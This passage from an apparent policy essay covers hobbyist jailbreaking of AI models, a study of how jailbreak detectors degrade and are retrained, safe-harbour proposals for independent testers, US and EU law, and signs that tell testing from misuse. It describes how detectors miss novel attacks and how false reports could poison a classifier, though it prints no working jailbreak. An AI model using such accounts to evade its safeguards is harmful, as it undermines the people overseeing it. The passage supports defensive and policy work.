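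The participants had also worked as a group. They described adapting one another's prompts and were careful to credit other people's ideas. The discussions included a game designer, a professor and an unemployed person, a range that a company with 10 staff testers would have trouble matching. This variety matters because two people with the same training may miss the same weakness.

But hobbyists rarely know what the lab wants to learn. A contest gives participants fixed questions and a standard for success, while a hobbyist who gets a rude poem out of a model may think they have found something important. Several participants doubted that offensive language was the most serious problem. Without a stated scope, people tend to look for whatever is entertaining or easy to screenshot, and may pay less attention to rare but dangerous failures.

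Hobbyists also keep poor records. Most participants had no organised system for saving their prompts and results, though many thought they should have one. One described a "jumbled mess" of notes. A hobbyist may therefore remember the attempt that worked and forget 40 that failed, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

Finally, unpaid testers have no protection if a classifier flags their account. They can only claim good faith, while employees and contractors can point to an agreement. People who need their account for work have the most to lose from a ban, so a lab may hear mostly from testers who have little at stake or a spare account.

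### How detectors age

Labs need new examples of jailbreaks because a classifier trained on older attacks may miss newer ones. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens. They arranged about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests by date, from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged for the other nine. Over that time, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

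They then retrained the detector every week on the requests that had arrived since the start. They set the thresholds so that the unchanged and retrained detectors each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Over the whole test, the unchanged detector missed about 42 of every 1,000 jailbreaks, and the retrained one missed 3. Retraining restored the detector without the extra false positives that lowering the threshold would have caused.

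Surprisingly, nobody had to label the new examples. Each week's detector labelled requests as jailbreaks or not, and the next week's detector was trained on those labels. This worked as well as using human labels throughout, provided that people had labelled the first month of examples. When they had labelled only the first week, the detector did clearly worse. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for one trained entirely on human labels.

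If attacks change slowly, a lab's own traffic contains enough examples to keep a detector current, so the study doesn't show that the lab needs hobbyists to report every jailbreak. Reports matter more when someone invents a new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from their data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A detector that labels its own training data may label such an attack harmless and then train on the wrong label.

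Piet and colleagues also built a second system to look for unfamiliar jailbreaks. It took prompts that had led to a harmful answer and checked whether the same approach worked with other harmful questions. It caught 51% of one new kind of attack and 79% of the other, but it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, ten times the rate in the main test. They suggest using it to alert human analysts to possible new threats. An outsider's report could also alert them, and someone has usually already checked that the reported method works.

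The miss rate would probably be higher than 0.3% in a real service. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks reused only 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Each was paired with a different harmful question, but the detector could still encounter the same wording many times. The study also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to avoid it.

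Still, hobbyists had supplied most of the raw material. The 76 prompts came from a site they had filled, and many of the others came from Reddit, Discord and similar places. The votes gave the researchers a rough measure of which jailbreaks were popular on a given day. This is a strong reason for labs to read such sites in bulk, whatever they think of the people who use them.

A lab shouldn't train a classifier directly on user reports, because someone who wanted to weaken the filter could send hundreds of reports claiming that dangerous requests were harmless. The lab can protect itself by testing reported jailbreaks and having staff check a sample of reported false positives. It can also compare reports from different people, since 50 similar complaints from unconnected accounts are harder to fake than 50 from one.

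### The case for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) is the best-known proposal for a safe harbour. It argues that rules written to stop misuse also deter independent researchers, who risk a ban or a lawsuit for running the same tests as a company's own staff. Companies give some researchers special access, but this lets them choose who examines their products.

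Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules, and a technical one, which would protect those people's accounts from suspension. Because a company can't easily recognise a researcher from requests alone, they suggest that it could let trusted outside bodies such as universities vouch for people, or give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal.

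Relying on a university to vouch for testers would help academics much more than hobbyists. The person at the cannabis farm had no institution to vouch for them, and many of the accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023 were anonymous. An appeal would suit hobbyists better because they could show what they had tested and how they had handled the results. But the appeal would come only after a ban, so a cautious person might still decide not to test.

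*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group of colleagues, extended the idea from protection to reporting. It called for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour, and a way to share reports among all the companies affected. The two proposals support each other, since people are more likely to send a detailed report when the company can't use it as grounds for a ban.

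A lab can make a safe harbour from bans depend on what people do. Claiming to be a researcher would not be enough, because attackers can claim that too. The lab could require people to use their own accounts, stop once they have shown that a safeguard fails, avoid other people's data and report promptly. An attacker who met all those conditions would have given up most of what made the attack useful.

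Another objection to a general safe harbour applies only to the most dangerous subjects. A complete set of instructions for a pathogen is dangerous even on a well-meaning person's computer, because someone may steal or publish it. A lab could reasonably exclude such tests from the safe harbour and require permission first. It could still protect people who find a weakness by accident and report it at once, since they would otherwise be safest saying nothing.

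Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or a person from suing over a sexual image made from their photograph. A hobbyist who tests one jailbreak on four companies' models would need a promise from each, and the weakest would determine the risk.

### What American and European law protects

In the United States, hobbyists with their own paid accounts have a reasonable defence against the main federal computer fraud law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they misuse access they already have. Asking a forbidden question through an ordinary account seems closer to misuse. A company could reply that its filter closes off part of the system, much as Microsoft argued about its copyrighted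 software in the Storm-2139 case.

The Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. This helps, but the policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or state charges, and the department can change it. It is also unclear how much hobbyist probing counts as security research. Finding a way to read other users' chats clearly does, but testing whether a model refuses too many biology questions probably doesn't. However, that kind of test is also the least likely to bring anyone to court.

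European law doesn't give hobbyists a general right to test either. A 2013 directive requires EU countries to criminalise deliberately entering a computer system without permission by breaking a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Each country writes its own version of the offence, so the risk depends partly on where the tester lives. As in the United States, testers who use their own accounts can argue that they had permission to enter.

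The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a safe harbour. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators over their tests or publications.

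The protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data about users, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These conditions are close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, and they show that large companies can accept such terms.

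The promise would probably not help most hobbyists, because it covers evaluators to whom a company gives this access. Someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary subscription hasn't been given that access. A company could extend the same conditions to everyone who sends a report, without waiting for a change in the law.

### Sorting people by what they do

A lab can use its logs to see much of what people do, but not why they do it. It can learn more from five kinds of conduct than from a count of blocked requests.

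| Conduct | Consistent with testing | Points towards harm | Where a lab can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content sought | Just enough to show that a safeguard failed | Complete instructions, refined until they would work | Requests and answers |
| Victims | Nobody, or people who agreed | Real people who did not agree | Uploaded photographs and names |
| Credentials | The person's own account | Stolen keys, or new accounts opened after bans | Login and payment records |
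| Sale | None | Selling access or working methods | Mostly outside the lab's records |
| Disclosure | A report to the lab | A working method shared with people who want to use it | Incoming reports and public forums |

Stolen credentials are among the easiest cases to judge, since no honest test of a filter requires a stolen key. The lab should cancel the key at once, but it shouldn't automatically ban the account, because the account belongs to the victim of the theft. New accounts take more care to judge, because a careful tester may use several to check whether a filter treats people differently, while someone who opens a new one after every ban is avoiding a penalty.

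Harm to another person also justifies quick action, whatever purpose the user gives. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees saw little harm in a rude answer that only the person who provoked it would see. Leaked private information is different because it harms somebody else, even if the attacker needed 20 attempts to get it. For the same reason, a lab can treat an insulting poem about the user more leniently than one about a named classmate.

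The content of a request is harder to judge on its own, as the methamphetamine game shows. People's behavior after a success reveals more. A player who gets part of a recipe has won and will probably move on to another goal, while somebody who wants the drug has reason to ask about quantities, missing ingredients and mistakes. The first flagged request won't show this difference, so a lab should read the rest of the conversation before it bans anyone.

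Sales and disclosure happen largely outside the lab's own systems. Selling access to a jailbroken model is strong evidence of harm, but a lab may learn of it only by watching forums or from a complaint. Reporting a flaw promptly is good evidence that a person wanted it fixed, but failing to report it shows very little.

These signs can also conflict. Someone on Discord may use their own account, seek only fictional violence and harm nobody, yet ask friends to keep a jailbreak private so that it keeps working. The lab can add the jailbreak to its tests and leave the person alone. If the same person starts selling the jailbreak to people who make sexual images of classmates, the lab has good reason to ban the account and keep the evidence, even if its wording hasn't changed.
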